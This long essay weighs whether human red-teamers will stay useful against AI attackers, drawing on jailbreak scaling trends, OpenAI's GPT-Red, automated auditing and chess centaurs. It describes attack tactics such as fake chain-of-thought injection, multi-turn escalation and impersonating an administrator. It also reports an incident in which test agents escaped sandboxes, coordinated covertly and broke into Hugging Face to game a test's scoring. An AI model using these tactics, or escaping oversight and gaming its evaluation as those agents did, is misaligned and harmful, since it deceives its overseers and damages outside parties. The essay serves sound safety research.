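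The forecast also goes beyond the data, since the strongest attacker in the experiment scored only 0.62. The formula assumes that only the gap matters, so a human at 0.898 facing a target at 0.95 should do as well as a model at 0.62 facing a target at 0.78. That may be true, but nobody has tested attackers in the upper range. The fit is also weak for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the most capable targets, and the forecast's reliability matters most for targets like these.

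The exam measures capability poorly near the top of its scale. A human attacker would succeed on 4.6% of requests against a target scoring 0.97 and on 0.7% against one scoring 0.99, so a difference of two exam points changes the odds almost sevenfold. If the answer key were wrong on 2% of the questions, a model that knew everything would score 0.98, and the exam could not measure the range in which human attackers almost always fail. The first version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 pairs. The later title replaces "laws" with "trends", which suits the evidence better.

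### More attempts, and lessons from old ones

Human red-teamers seldom work alone or stop after 25 attempts. In the forecast's worst case, a person breaks 0.7% of requests. If 100 people each made 25 independent attempts at the same request, the chance that at least one of them broke it would be about 50%.

Real attempts are not independent, since people tend to think of the same tricks. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes how much this matters when a model is sampled *k* times. With no injected attack or only a weak one, the probability that every sample is safe shrinks like a power of *k*. If the power were one half, halving that probability would take four times as many samples. With a strong injection, the probability shrinks exponentially, which is far quicker. Outclassed attackers are presumably nearer to the first case, so a crowd of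 them would gain less than the 50% suggests, and better attacks would help more than additional people.

The experiment leaves out most of the ways people improve their attacks. Methods such as PAIR and Crescendo revise an attack within one request, then start over on the next. A person who gets past the target on the third request will try the same approach on the fourth, and may tell colleagues about it. Over a campaign of several weeks, one good discovery could account for most of the successes, even though the person's exam score stayed the same.

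This objection is weaker when people are compared with AI attackers, because a program can also keep a record of its attempts. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, the attacking models improved by reading about their own earlier failures. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got past GPT-4o's safeguards on 97.5% of requests, which matched expert human red-teamers. Learning during a campaign is a reason to expect people to do better than the formula predicts, but it gives them a lasting advantage only if they learn things that AI attackers cannot.

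The choice of method matters as well. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), which tests closed models, reports one with a headline attack success rate of 2.19% but a rate of 11.16% for attacks spread over several turns. That fivefold difference from changing the form of attack is larger than the one the formula gives for improving a target from 0.90 to 0.95. People who invent a new form of attack could therefore raise their success rate by more than a new generation of models lowered it. Testing four existing methods can't show how often that happens.

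### Is it ability that protects the target?

The premise that general ability makes models robust has held up worst. In Panfilov and colleagues' own data, early Llama models from Meta had low exam scores but resisted attacks better than the trend predicts. Meta had trained them heavily to refuse, and a model can refuse a request without understanding the trick behind it.

Later models differ just as much. VentureBeat reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, where 4.7% of attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against GPT-5.1. For capability alone to explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the formula would require them to be one unit apart on the logit scale, like exam scores of 0.92 and 0.80. All three are flagship models released in November 2025, and they are not that far apart. The formula describes jailbreaks,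 so applying it to injections is only a rough check, but the relation between capability and robustness was also weak in the 2025 injection competition.

VentureBeat reported an even larger change within a single model. In tests by the security companies SPLX and NeuralTrust, 89% of attacks on GPT-5 worked at first, but less than 1% did within two weeks of patching. In the formula, that drop would correspond to raising a target's exam score from 0.50 to 0.98. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 became more capable in those two weeks, so the drop shows that a success rate can change greatly without a change in ability. The new rate probably overstates how safe the model had become, because OpenAI may have blocked the particular attacks in the tests while leaving others open.

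Experiments that vary model size also point toward this view. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that larger models were not consistently harder to break without explicit safety training, but that they needed fewer examples of attacks to become robust when given such training. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, which is more relevant here than most because the attackers were people. Larger models resisted them better, but there were just three sizes, and the improvement appeared only in models trained on human feedback.

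These results suggest a revised view, in which capability enables a target model to recognize a trick and safety training determines whether it uses that ability. Capability and safety training have both been improving, so human attackers might well succeed less often in future, even if the original argument is wrong about why.

Why targets become robust matters for human testers, however. If they are robust because they are cleverer than the attacker, AI attackers that keep pace will go on succeeding while people fail. But if they are robust because developers have trained them on known attacks, success rates would fall for AI attackers too, and people would not necessarily lose ground to them. People might gain ground, since this training protects least against new kinds of attack. Amateurs have beaten Go programs far stronger than any person, which shows that a very capable system can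 still have large blind spots.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give models of different ability the same safety training and have the same people and AI attackers test all of them. If the human success rate fell faster than the AI attackers' rate as the targets became more capable, the capability gap would be the likely cause.

### Attackers trained for the job

The formula assumes that skill at attacking comes from general ability. But developers can also train a model specifically to attack by rewarding it whenever it succeeds, which can turn a fairly weak model into a strong attacker. Such a model would lie far above the line, and its exam score would be a poor measure of how dangerous it was.

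Panfilov and colleagues reply that trained attackers transfer poorly. An attacker that has learned one target's weaknesses is much less effective against another, so general ability should still determine how well it does against new targets. This was a reasonable reply at the time, but OpenAI's later work on GPT-Red weakens it. OpenAI tested the trained attacker against GPT-5.1 in scenarios with different settings and goals from those in its training, and it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

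GPT-Red's result is evidence about transfer, but it doesn't show how much weaker than its target an attacker can be at the start, or that training can enable a weak model to beat a much more capable one. The human rate of 13%, compared with GPT-Red's 84%, looks consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it. GPT-Red had practiced attacking extensively, so its lead may come more from training than from a difference in general ability.

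The objection gives reasons both for and against expecting human red-teamers to keep up. An experienced red-teamer may, through training, attack much better than a clever beginner with a higher exam score. But an AI attacker can get far more practice. If practice matters more than general ability, people could fall behind AI attackers even against targets that are no more capable than the people themselves.

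### Models that nobody can jailbreak

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecasts that in July 2027 a company will release a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons. In the scenario, the public is protected because the model is extremely robust to jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues cite the scenario for the idea that models will become impossible to jailbreak, but object that it offers no empirical evidence.

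Their own formula doesn't lead to that conclusion. It gives a success rate above zero for any finite gap, and for a model that hundreds of millions of people use, a very small rate can still mean many successes. It also gives an attacker as capable as the target a substantial chance of success, however capable both are, so only people who attack without a similarly capable AI become less likely to succeed as models improve. *AI 2027* could still be right about its model if safety training had improved enough by then, but that argument doesn't depend on attackers being outclassed.

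## The view that people find kinds of failure machines miss

The second view is that people will keep finding unfamiliar kinds of attack, which safety training protects against least. Its proponents argue that an automated attacker searches a space that somebody defined. However well it searches, it won't detect that something is missing from that space, but a person testing the same model might.

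Ahmad and colleagues give a practical version of the argument. They find outside testers especially useful when a system is so new that nobody can be confident what a benchmark should measure. When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore as they choose.

GPT-Red, OpenAI's AI attacker, has much less freedom. Wallace and colleagues explain that each of its training environments fixes what it can control and what counts as success. In a web-browsing task, for example, it may rewrite only one search result. An attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. This is sensible, since GPT-Red could otherwise win by changing things that no outsider could reach. But it would also get no reward for using a route that the designers had overlooked and real outsiders could take.

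An example from the same project complicates the argument. In one task, the target model was told never to output symbols or pictograms. An attacker model asked it to reply in Chinese, knowing that the checking program would count the characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often used ambiguous cases like this. The attacker had found a flaw in how people designed the task, which is supposed to be a human strength. But it only exploited the flaw, and someone else had to recognize that the fault lay in the test rather than the target.

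### New wordings, new tactics and new harms

Whether machines can find anything new depends on what "new" means. A new wording varies a known attack. A new tactic makes the target fail in a different way, though the result may be familiar, such as a leaked password. A new kind of harm is a bad result that nobody had thought to list.

AI attackers have already written huge numbers of new wordings for attacks and found at least one new tactic. The clearest case of a new kind of harm came from AI agents taking a test, and no attacker, human or AI, had set out to cause it.

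### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker model learns by trying attacks and receiving a reward when one works. Suppose it knows two tactics, one that works in 60% of attempts and one that works in 50%. If it uses the better tactic for a share *s* of its attempts, its success rate per attempt is

0.6*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) = 0.5 + 0.1*s*.

This is highest when *s* is 1, so training pushes the attacker to drop the second tactic, even though an owner would want to know about both.

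Training can also settle on the wrong tactic. A third tactic might work 90% of the time, but an attacker that happened to succeed early with another one might try it only once in 10,000 attempts. The attacker would then have only about a 10% chance of trying the best tactic at all in its next 1,000 attempts.

One remedy, which OpenAI described in 2024, is to give the attacker a bonus for attacks that differ from its past attempts. In the example with two tactics, suppose a successful attack earns 1 point and an unfamiliar one earns a bonus of 0.2. Once the better tactic is no longer unfamiliar, it earns 0.6 points on average and the neglected one earns 0.7, so the attacker goes back to the neglected one. If the bonus were 0.7, however, an unfamiliar attack that never worked would earn more than a familiar one that worked 60% of the time. The attacker would then produce original but useless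 attacks, as some earlier automated methods did. A designer can avoid this by giving the bonus only when the attack succeeds.

The program also needs a way to measure how different two attacks are. If it compares their wording, the attacker can keep earning the bonus by rephrasing one tactic. OpenAI reports that more capable models help because they are better at identifying how attacks differ.

Another remedy is to train the attacker against many targets. Suppose one tactic works 90% of the time on the first target and 10% on the second, while another tactic does the reverse. An attacker that always uses the same tactic succeeds half the time. One that probes its target and then chooses can approach 90%, so rewarding success is enough to encourage it to learn both. In Wallace and colleagues' early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of tactics.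 When they trained one against nine defenders, many of the attacks it found for one defender did not work on the others, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

These remedies widen the range of tactics but don't change what counts as a failure. An older method from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) had the same limit. It covered a wider range of inputs than other automated methods and drew toxic replies from a chatbot that human experts had fitted with safeguards. But the attacking model was rewarded for replies that a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, labelled toxic. However varied its prompts, it wasn't rewarded for finding harms that the classifier didn't recognise.

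### What people found first

The best human example is still the testers who heard GPT-4o answer in an imitation of the user's voice. The imitation was unintended, so the testers had noticed a kind of harm that had no safeguard yet, rather than found a clever way past an existing one.

Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators got around the developers' attempts to block sexually explicit pictures by using what Ahmad and colleagues call "visual synonyms", harmless things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened its defences before releasing the system. People were also using role-play, fictional framing and gradual escalation before programs such as Crescendo automated them. People also discovered prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison named in 2022.

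Being first is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any automated attackers in 2022 were good enough to compete. People would have found most failures first even with no special talent for it. The voice imitation is better evidence, because an attacker limited to text could not have heard it. But a program that compares voices could have caught the imitation if someone had told it to check. The people contributed by noticing the problem without being told to look for it.

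A fairer test would give an AI system the same access and time as the human testers, a model to act as judge, and instructions to report anything odd. The system would probably report many oddities that didn't matter, so the comparison would have to count the time people spent sorting through them.

### The fake chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the attacker plants text that imitates this reasoning, and the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-Red found this tactic during training, after starting with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions.

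The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the researchers had never seen this class of attack. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it independently at about the same time. The case counts against the claim that AI attackers can only rearrange what people have taught them, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red found an attack people would have missed.

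It is debatable how new the tactic was. Attackers had long pretended to be someone the target trusts, and GPT-Red did so when it posed as an administrator to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Pretending to be the target's own reasoning extends that idea. In practice, though, the tactic behaved like a separate class of failure. It worked on a wide range of models, and training against it brought a large improvement. On a benchmark of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

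People still played a part in this discovery. GPT-Red's reward depended on whether an attack worked, not on whether it was a new kind of attack. The researchers looked at attacks from different stages of training and recognised that some of them worked in the same new way. A language model could probably do much of that sorting too. Finding what attacks have in common after they have succeeded is a more limited task than noticing an unexpected harm.

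### GPT-Red's blind spots

GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over a long conversation and at hiding instructions in images. OpenAI said human testers would keep covering those gaps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). The Next Web adds that people keep catching things GPT-Red misses, but gives no examples.

These weaknesses are poor evidence for a lasting human advantage. Wallace and colleagues attribute them to less training, which they plan to extend, and GPT-Red has already made some progress with images. In one scenario it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious link in its design. A tester who specialises in long conversations may outperform GPT-Red only until its next version.

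Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red missed, but they don't report any. One of their results suggests the opposite. They replayed human attacks from the Gray Swan competition against GPT-5.6, and none worked once a person had corrected a single grading error. If the participants had used tactics far outside GPT-Red's range, some of those attacks should have worked. But the participants had written them for older models and had no chance to revise them, so the result is weak evidence of what people would find if they attacked GPT-5.6 directly.

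Wallace and colleagues also kept some scenarios and classes of attack out of GPT-5.6's training to test how well it would resist them. Depending on the test, it resisted between just over half and 89% of these attacks. Training on known attacks clearly helps against unfamiliar ones, but a human or AI that finds a new class can still get many attacks through.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not agreed to this and OpenAI had not intended it, so it was not red-teaming. But it was a serious failure outside the scope set by the test's designers, which makes it a useful check on whether people or machines notice such failures.

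The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to obtain a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. They worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, but could install software from a shared internal server. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another on the shared server, then used flaws in it to reach the internet.

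Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, published in August. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

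OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) make it possible to trace who or what noticed the problem, and when.

| 2026 | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The training and tests went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network, and staff traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
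| 5 July | After the shared server failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in | Hugging Face removed the intruders and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

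People saw the first signs about six weeks before the break-in. In June, the staff who investigated the alert recognised that agents were using the server as a message board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The second view relies on people noticing when something falls outside the plan. Several people did notice in this case, but they treated what they saw as a fault in one test rather than a sign of a new kind of failure.

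AI did more of the detection work at Hugging Face. Language models sorted through the company's security signals and helped pick out the pattern that revealed the attack. But such a system is designed to look for break-ins. The intruders were identified as OpenAI's test agents after OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. It had no test of how readily a model will compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym until it built one after the incident. It also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using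 what it learned from the incident.

Still, a monitoring program with general instructions to look for unauthorised access might have caught the attack, if someone had decided to run it, even if nobody had imagined a message board for AI agents. One agent wrote that it was attacking another company and that this was arguably unauthorised. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join. This weakens the case for human imagination, at least for harms that models describe in their own reasoning as they cause them.

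It is also debatable how new the harm was. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a different model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, a day before announcing its part in the attack. Cheating on tests was also an old problem, and Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. The combination seems to have been new, in that agents that should have worked separately organised themselves and attacked an outside company to improve their scores. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The attack surprised even one of METR's investigators, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows.

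Reconstructing the attack was too big a job for people alone. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The researchers chose the questions and decided which answers to believe.

Like the attacker that asked for a reply in Chinese, the agents in ExploitGym found mistakes in a setup that people had designed. They used sandbox flaws that OpenAI's own testing had missed to pursue a better score instead of reporting them. Whether agents exploit or report such flaws may depend on what developers reward. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for pointing out that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If it works, the models under test could take over some of the work of noticing flaws.

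## The view that people move from attacking to setting objectives

According to the third view, people will stop writing attacks but will still choose which harms to look for, which products to test, and how bad a result must be to count as a failure. Even when a model reports a flaw in a test, someone else has chosen that test.

Moving people from attacking to setting objectives would bring red-teaming closer to its original purpose. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes the original practice as an exercise in critical thinking and argues that AI red-teaming has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models. It recommends that teams with a mix of skills examine whole systems, including how models, users and their surroundings interact.

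### What people fix before GPT-Red starts

Wallace and colleagues built most of GPT-Red's training environments from tasks OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web or writing code. The environment pauses the target partway through its task and lets GPT-Red alter something the target is about to read. The researchers set the terms of the attack beforehand, as in these two examples.

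| | Prompt injection in an email | Jailbreak in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | An assistant does a job for a user and reads the user's mail | A user talks to a chatbot, for example about fixing software |
| What the attacker may change | The body of one email | The user's messages |
| Goal | For example, to get hold of private data | Help with something OpenAI forbids, such as writing malware |
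| Success | The target carries out the harmful action, and the attack has kept to the rules | The reply comes close to the most harmful answer possible |

Each of these choices excludes some attackers from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red isn't allowed to edit the file where users keep standing instructions for a coding agent, because Wallace and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker couldn't. Its training therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can edit that file, nor does it cover one who can plant text in two separate emails.

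Defining success also requires judgements about what matters. The target earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task. If resistance were enough, a target could score perfectly by refusing to read any email, so the researchers had to decide that being useless was a failure too. In the jailbreak environments, they reject attacks that already contain forbidden material and ask only for a translation or a similar change, on the grounds that the user learns nothing new. That makes sense for weapon instructions, where the danger lies in the information, but less sense for threats, because translating a threat can help it reach its victim.

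People gave GPT-Red three objectives when it attacked the vending machine agent in OpenAI's office: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three. Its task did not include judging whether cancelling someone else's order was worse than getting a discount, a difference that might matter a good deal to the machine's owner.

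Software chooses some of the cases, however. During training, a program draws a task and a target, then selects a suitable place for the attack and a matching goal. In a separate exercise with ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red chose which one to attack next. The researchers control the stock of tasks, the kinds of goal and the rules.

### Expertise and standing

There are two arguments for leaving these choices to people. The argument from expertise is that people know more than models about users, places and harms. The argument from standing is that people have a right to decide what is unacceptable, regardless of how much they know, because they will live with the results or have to answer for them. In practice, companies respond to both arguments by involving more people, so the two are easy to confuse.

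Companies argue for human testers mostly on the basis of expertise. Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers for their knowledge of regional politics, culture, law and medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that AI research mostly takes place in Western settings and models learn mainly from English text, so testers elsewhere may have to redefine the harms as well as translate the tests. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, one participant says that human experts must supply the first examples and principles in a new field, because an automated tool would have nothing to start from.

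These claims depend on what models don't know yet, so they weaken as models learn more. Experts in a field also have less to add once they have supplied the first examples. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) cites older failures of automated content moderation, such as removing posts that showed women breastfeeding and missing hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. But those systems understood far less than current language models do, so the cases are poor evidence of what a current model would overlook. People may keep an advantage for longer where nobody has written the knowledge down, such as what a rumour means in one town. Even then, a model could ask them about it and choose the objectives itself.

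Standing, meaning a claim to help make a decision, does not depend on forecasting skill. For example, a chatbot might sometimes talk to people in a mental health crisis. A stricter setting would catch two more real crises in every 10,000 conversations, but would also needlessly refer 300 more people to emergency services. A model might forecast both numbers better than any doctor, but that would not settle whether catching two more crises justifies 300 needless referrals, and therefore whether a red-teamer should report those referrals as a failure. The users and the emergency services have standing to help decide that.

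Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) make the argument from standing in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, warning that excluding the public leaves the value judgements to the designers. Their example is social media, where companies first relied on their own employees to spot harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Better-informed employees might have corrected these mistakes, but a few companies would still have been deciding for everyone.

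The same essay also doubts that anyone can ever fully automate "such peculiarly human judgments", because the topics are contentious and people's ethical views change. This claim about what models can do could turn out to be wrong, since a model might follow changing opinions quite well, but the argument about the public doesn't depend on it.

Someone who cares only about how much harm a test prevents could reject the premise of the argument from standing, and would let whichever human or model predicts harm best choose the objectives. The argument establishes that people are entitled to set objectives, but they might use that right to authorise a model to do it and then stop paying attention.

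The argument from standing also does little to secure a role for professional red-teamers. Skill at breaking models gives them no more standing than a nurse or a bank customer to say which failures are intolerable. If standing is the lasting reason to involve people, the people who set objectives in future may not be the ones who write attacks now.

### Who chooses at OpenAI and Microsoft

At OpenAI, staff set the first testing priorities before outside red-teamers arrive. Ahmad and colleagues explain that these staff have seen early test results and know what abilities to expect from a model. The staff also consider past policy problems and likely uses. Ideally, each area of testing starts from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more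 for the image generator DALL-E 3.

Outside testers then make the list more specific or add to it. Testers of GPT-4, for example, found that it could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64. In response, OpenAI studied whether the model could encode text that another model could decode, a question that had not come from its own list.

But OpenAI chooses the outsiders. Gillespie and colleagues note that it consulted more than 50 experts on GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and from the teams that police online platforms. Ahmad and colleagues themselves call for more public input into how models should behave and for someone outside the company to set thresholds, which amounts to admitting that inviting experts doesn't give the public a say.

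Microsoft's red team defines its categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI and leaves fixes to the product teams. Some of its objectives involve no attacker. In one operation, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, then labelled the genders by hand in 50 images for each prompt. In other operations, testers played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. The team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies.

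An AI attacker trained to get forbidden content would have no reason to try either, because the user isn't asking for anything forbidden. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it than when an attacker extracts it, yet most research assumes an attacker. These cases are good evidence that the choice of objective matters, but weaker evidence that a person has to make it, since a model could also have suggested testing for gender bias, a well-known problem.

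In July 2026 Microsoft set up the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced both gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack who can join Microsoft's tests. Microsoft's reason is that many of the most serious failures require knowledge that no single internal team has.

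The gifts come without conditions, so the labs can pursue their own questions more freely than testers in a company's campaign can. But the sums are small. Pistorius (2026) reports $25,000 for Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000. The announcement also does not give the labs or the specialists a vote on which failures should delay a product.

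Most red-teamers have even less influence. Zhang and colleagues describe a workforce of salaried experts, contractors, gig workers paid by the task and volunteers. They fear that too much automation will give red-teamers less say in their work, as it may have done in content moderation. Companies there expected moderators to keep up with faster systems, and automated tools could add to their workload by flagging harmless posts. If red-teaming goes the same way, a few managers will set objectives while everyone else checks what the machines produce.

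Gillespie and colleagues draw the same comparison and add that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request or to voice concerns in public. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share two authors and both argue largely by analogy with moderation. Still, the analogy exposes a weakness in the third view, which assumes that people who no longer have to write attacks will move up to a more important job.

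### When a model writes the list

Models have been proposing objectives since at least 2024. That year, OpenAI described a method that gives a bonus for unfamiliar attacks. A person using it names a broad area, such as illicit advice, and GPT-4T suggests specific goals within that area, such as learning how to steal a car.

Automated auditing tools take over more of the work. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how models behave in invented situations. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing in ordinary language what to investigate. An auditor model makes up the setting, including any documents and software the target model can use, and holds a long conversation with the target. It can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. Anthropic's Bloom similarly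 expands a short description of a behaviour into many tests.

The first release of Petri included results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions, which required at least 1,554 conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a fairly small set of human instructions now shapes a large number of tests on widely used models.

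In tests using Petri, Anthropic's researchers gave models routine office work in fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the organisation to outsiders, occasionally when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A judge model can count these attempts, but people have to decide whether models should make them at all. Anthropic concluded that such reporting might prevent serious harm in principle but is generally inappropriate for current models, which often misunderstand what they see and could leak private information. Another organisation might reasonably decide otherwise.

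A program could write the seed instructions too. It could generate thousands, keep those that led to the most worrying scores and vary them. People would then control only the scoring criteria, which in Petri include deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Those criteria would limit what the program could find, as the classifier did in MIT's older method.

For now, audits seem to benefit from having a person involved. Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on five models, three of which were saboteurs that did not try to hide it. With a person in charge, the audit distinguished all three from the two harmless models. Working alone, the automated auditor exposed one. The person may have helped by choosing where to look, by interpreting the evidence better, or both, so the result supports human involvement in general more than it supports having people set objectives.

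People could also approve objectives that a model drafts. Suppose a model proposes 200 objectives for testing a medical chatbot, and a nurse strikes out 20 that make no sense. If the model has missed ten harms that she would have thought of on her own, she may not notice, because nothing on the list draws her attention to them. She would do better to write her own list before reading the model's.

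Whether the red-teamer's approval counts as a choice depends on why she was asked. If she was asked for her expertise, approval is a poor substitute because it leaves out the ten harms only she would have added. Approval may be enough if she was asked for her standing, just as a client who signs a contract drafted by a lawyer has agreed to it, provided the client understood it and was free to refuse. But nobody could read every combination of task and goal in a training run like GPT-Red's, so people could approve only general kinds of combinations.

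A company could check whether its reviewers are really choosing the objectives. Before sending them a model's list, it could remove a few objectives that everyone considers essential and add a few pointless ones. Reviewers who neither restored the missing objectives nor removed the pointless ones would be approving whatever the model proposed.

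## Does the chess record carry over to testing AI models?

Chess centaurs became a popular example of how people could stay useful alongside machines that outperform them. According to the essayist Gwern Branwen, Garry Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen both drew this lesson from centaurs, Cowen in the book *Average Is Over*. In remarks that avturchin collected, Gwern calls this "very irresponsible" because it encouraged complacency. Gwern argues that engines were obviously going to keep improving until the human partner became a burden, and thinks the same thing happened in Go within a year at most.

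One reader objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen should then not have done so either. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection. If chess is too unlike other work to generalise from, it can't show whether people will remain useful elsewhere. Whether the chess record carries over to red-teaming depends on why people stopped adding anything to chess engines, and whether those reasons apply to someone attacking a language model.

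### Where red-teaming differs from chess

The rules of chess determine who wins, so an engine that plays itself millions of times gets a correct result for every game. A red-teamer depends on the model's owner to define what counts as a failure, and on a judge, who can be wrong, to decide whether one occurred. Chess is therefore a better guide to red-teaming when a program can check whether the attack worked, such as an attempt to make a model leak a PIN, than when the goal is vaguer.

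Top-level chess also tends towards a draw, which leaves a human partner little to add. In shogi, or Japanese chess, stronger engines have instead pushed results towards a win for the side that moves first. Morooka (2026) reports in *将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に* that this side now wins 80% of the time in computer tournaments, even with a handicap. In both games, the engines seem to be approaching a result that no partner could improve. Red-teaming reaches a similar limit only when an AI attacker alone breaks every scenario, or when nothing can break the target. New products and abilities also keep adding scenarios.

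Another difference is that a chess team can play only one move each turn, so when a person wrongly vetoes the engine's choice, the team plays a worse move. Red-teamers can try both the AI's attack and the person's, and keep whichever works.

An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests how much this matters. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained ten versions of AlphaZero, a chess program that learns by playing itself, to play in different styles. They then matched these versions against ordinary AlphaZero from 74 openings, each favouring one side so that fewer games would be drawn. The best single version had a win rate of 54.3%. Choosing a version for each opening based on past results raised the rate to 57.2%, and choosing the best one in hindsight would have raised it to 58.6%. Red-teamers can always choose in hindsight, because they learn from the judge which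 attacks worked.

A person therefore doesn't become a liability just by suggesting bad attacks, unless the same money would have bought more useful AI attempts.

Finally, the rules of chess stay the same, while developers patch and replace their models, so a tester's knowledge of one model can be out of date within weeks. This probably hurts human testers more than automated ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, uses an attacker that rewrites its injections until they get through. If the owner trains a detector on those injections, the attacker runs the same loop against the new detector, whereas a person would have to start studying the target again. The attacker always responds to the latest defence and needs only one success. The loop can still fail, and the defences that held up best in the benchmark restricted where the inputs to a model's tools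 could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

### Two hundred attempts

Someone who wins one chess game in 200 against an engine is hopelessly outclassed. A red-teamer who succeeds once in 200 attempts may have found something the owner needs to fix. In Gray Swan's injection competition, 0.5% of attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

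1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

It takes 139 attempts to have an even chance and 598 to reach 95%.

But an average of 0.5% can come from very different situations, and the benefit of repeated attempts depends on which one applies.

| How the 0.5% average arises | Chance of breaking a randomly chosen scenario in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attempts succeed 0.5% of the time in every scenario | 63% |
| Attempts succeed 1% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest | 43% |
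| Attempts succeed 5% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest | 10% |

The competition differed from the first row. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced around 500 in each scenario, and independent attempts with a 0.5% chance of success each would have broken Opus 4.5 in about 34 scenarios.

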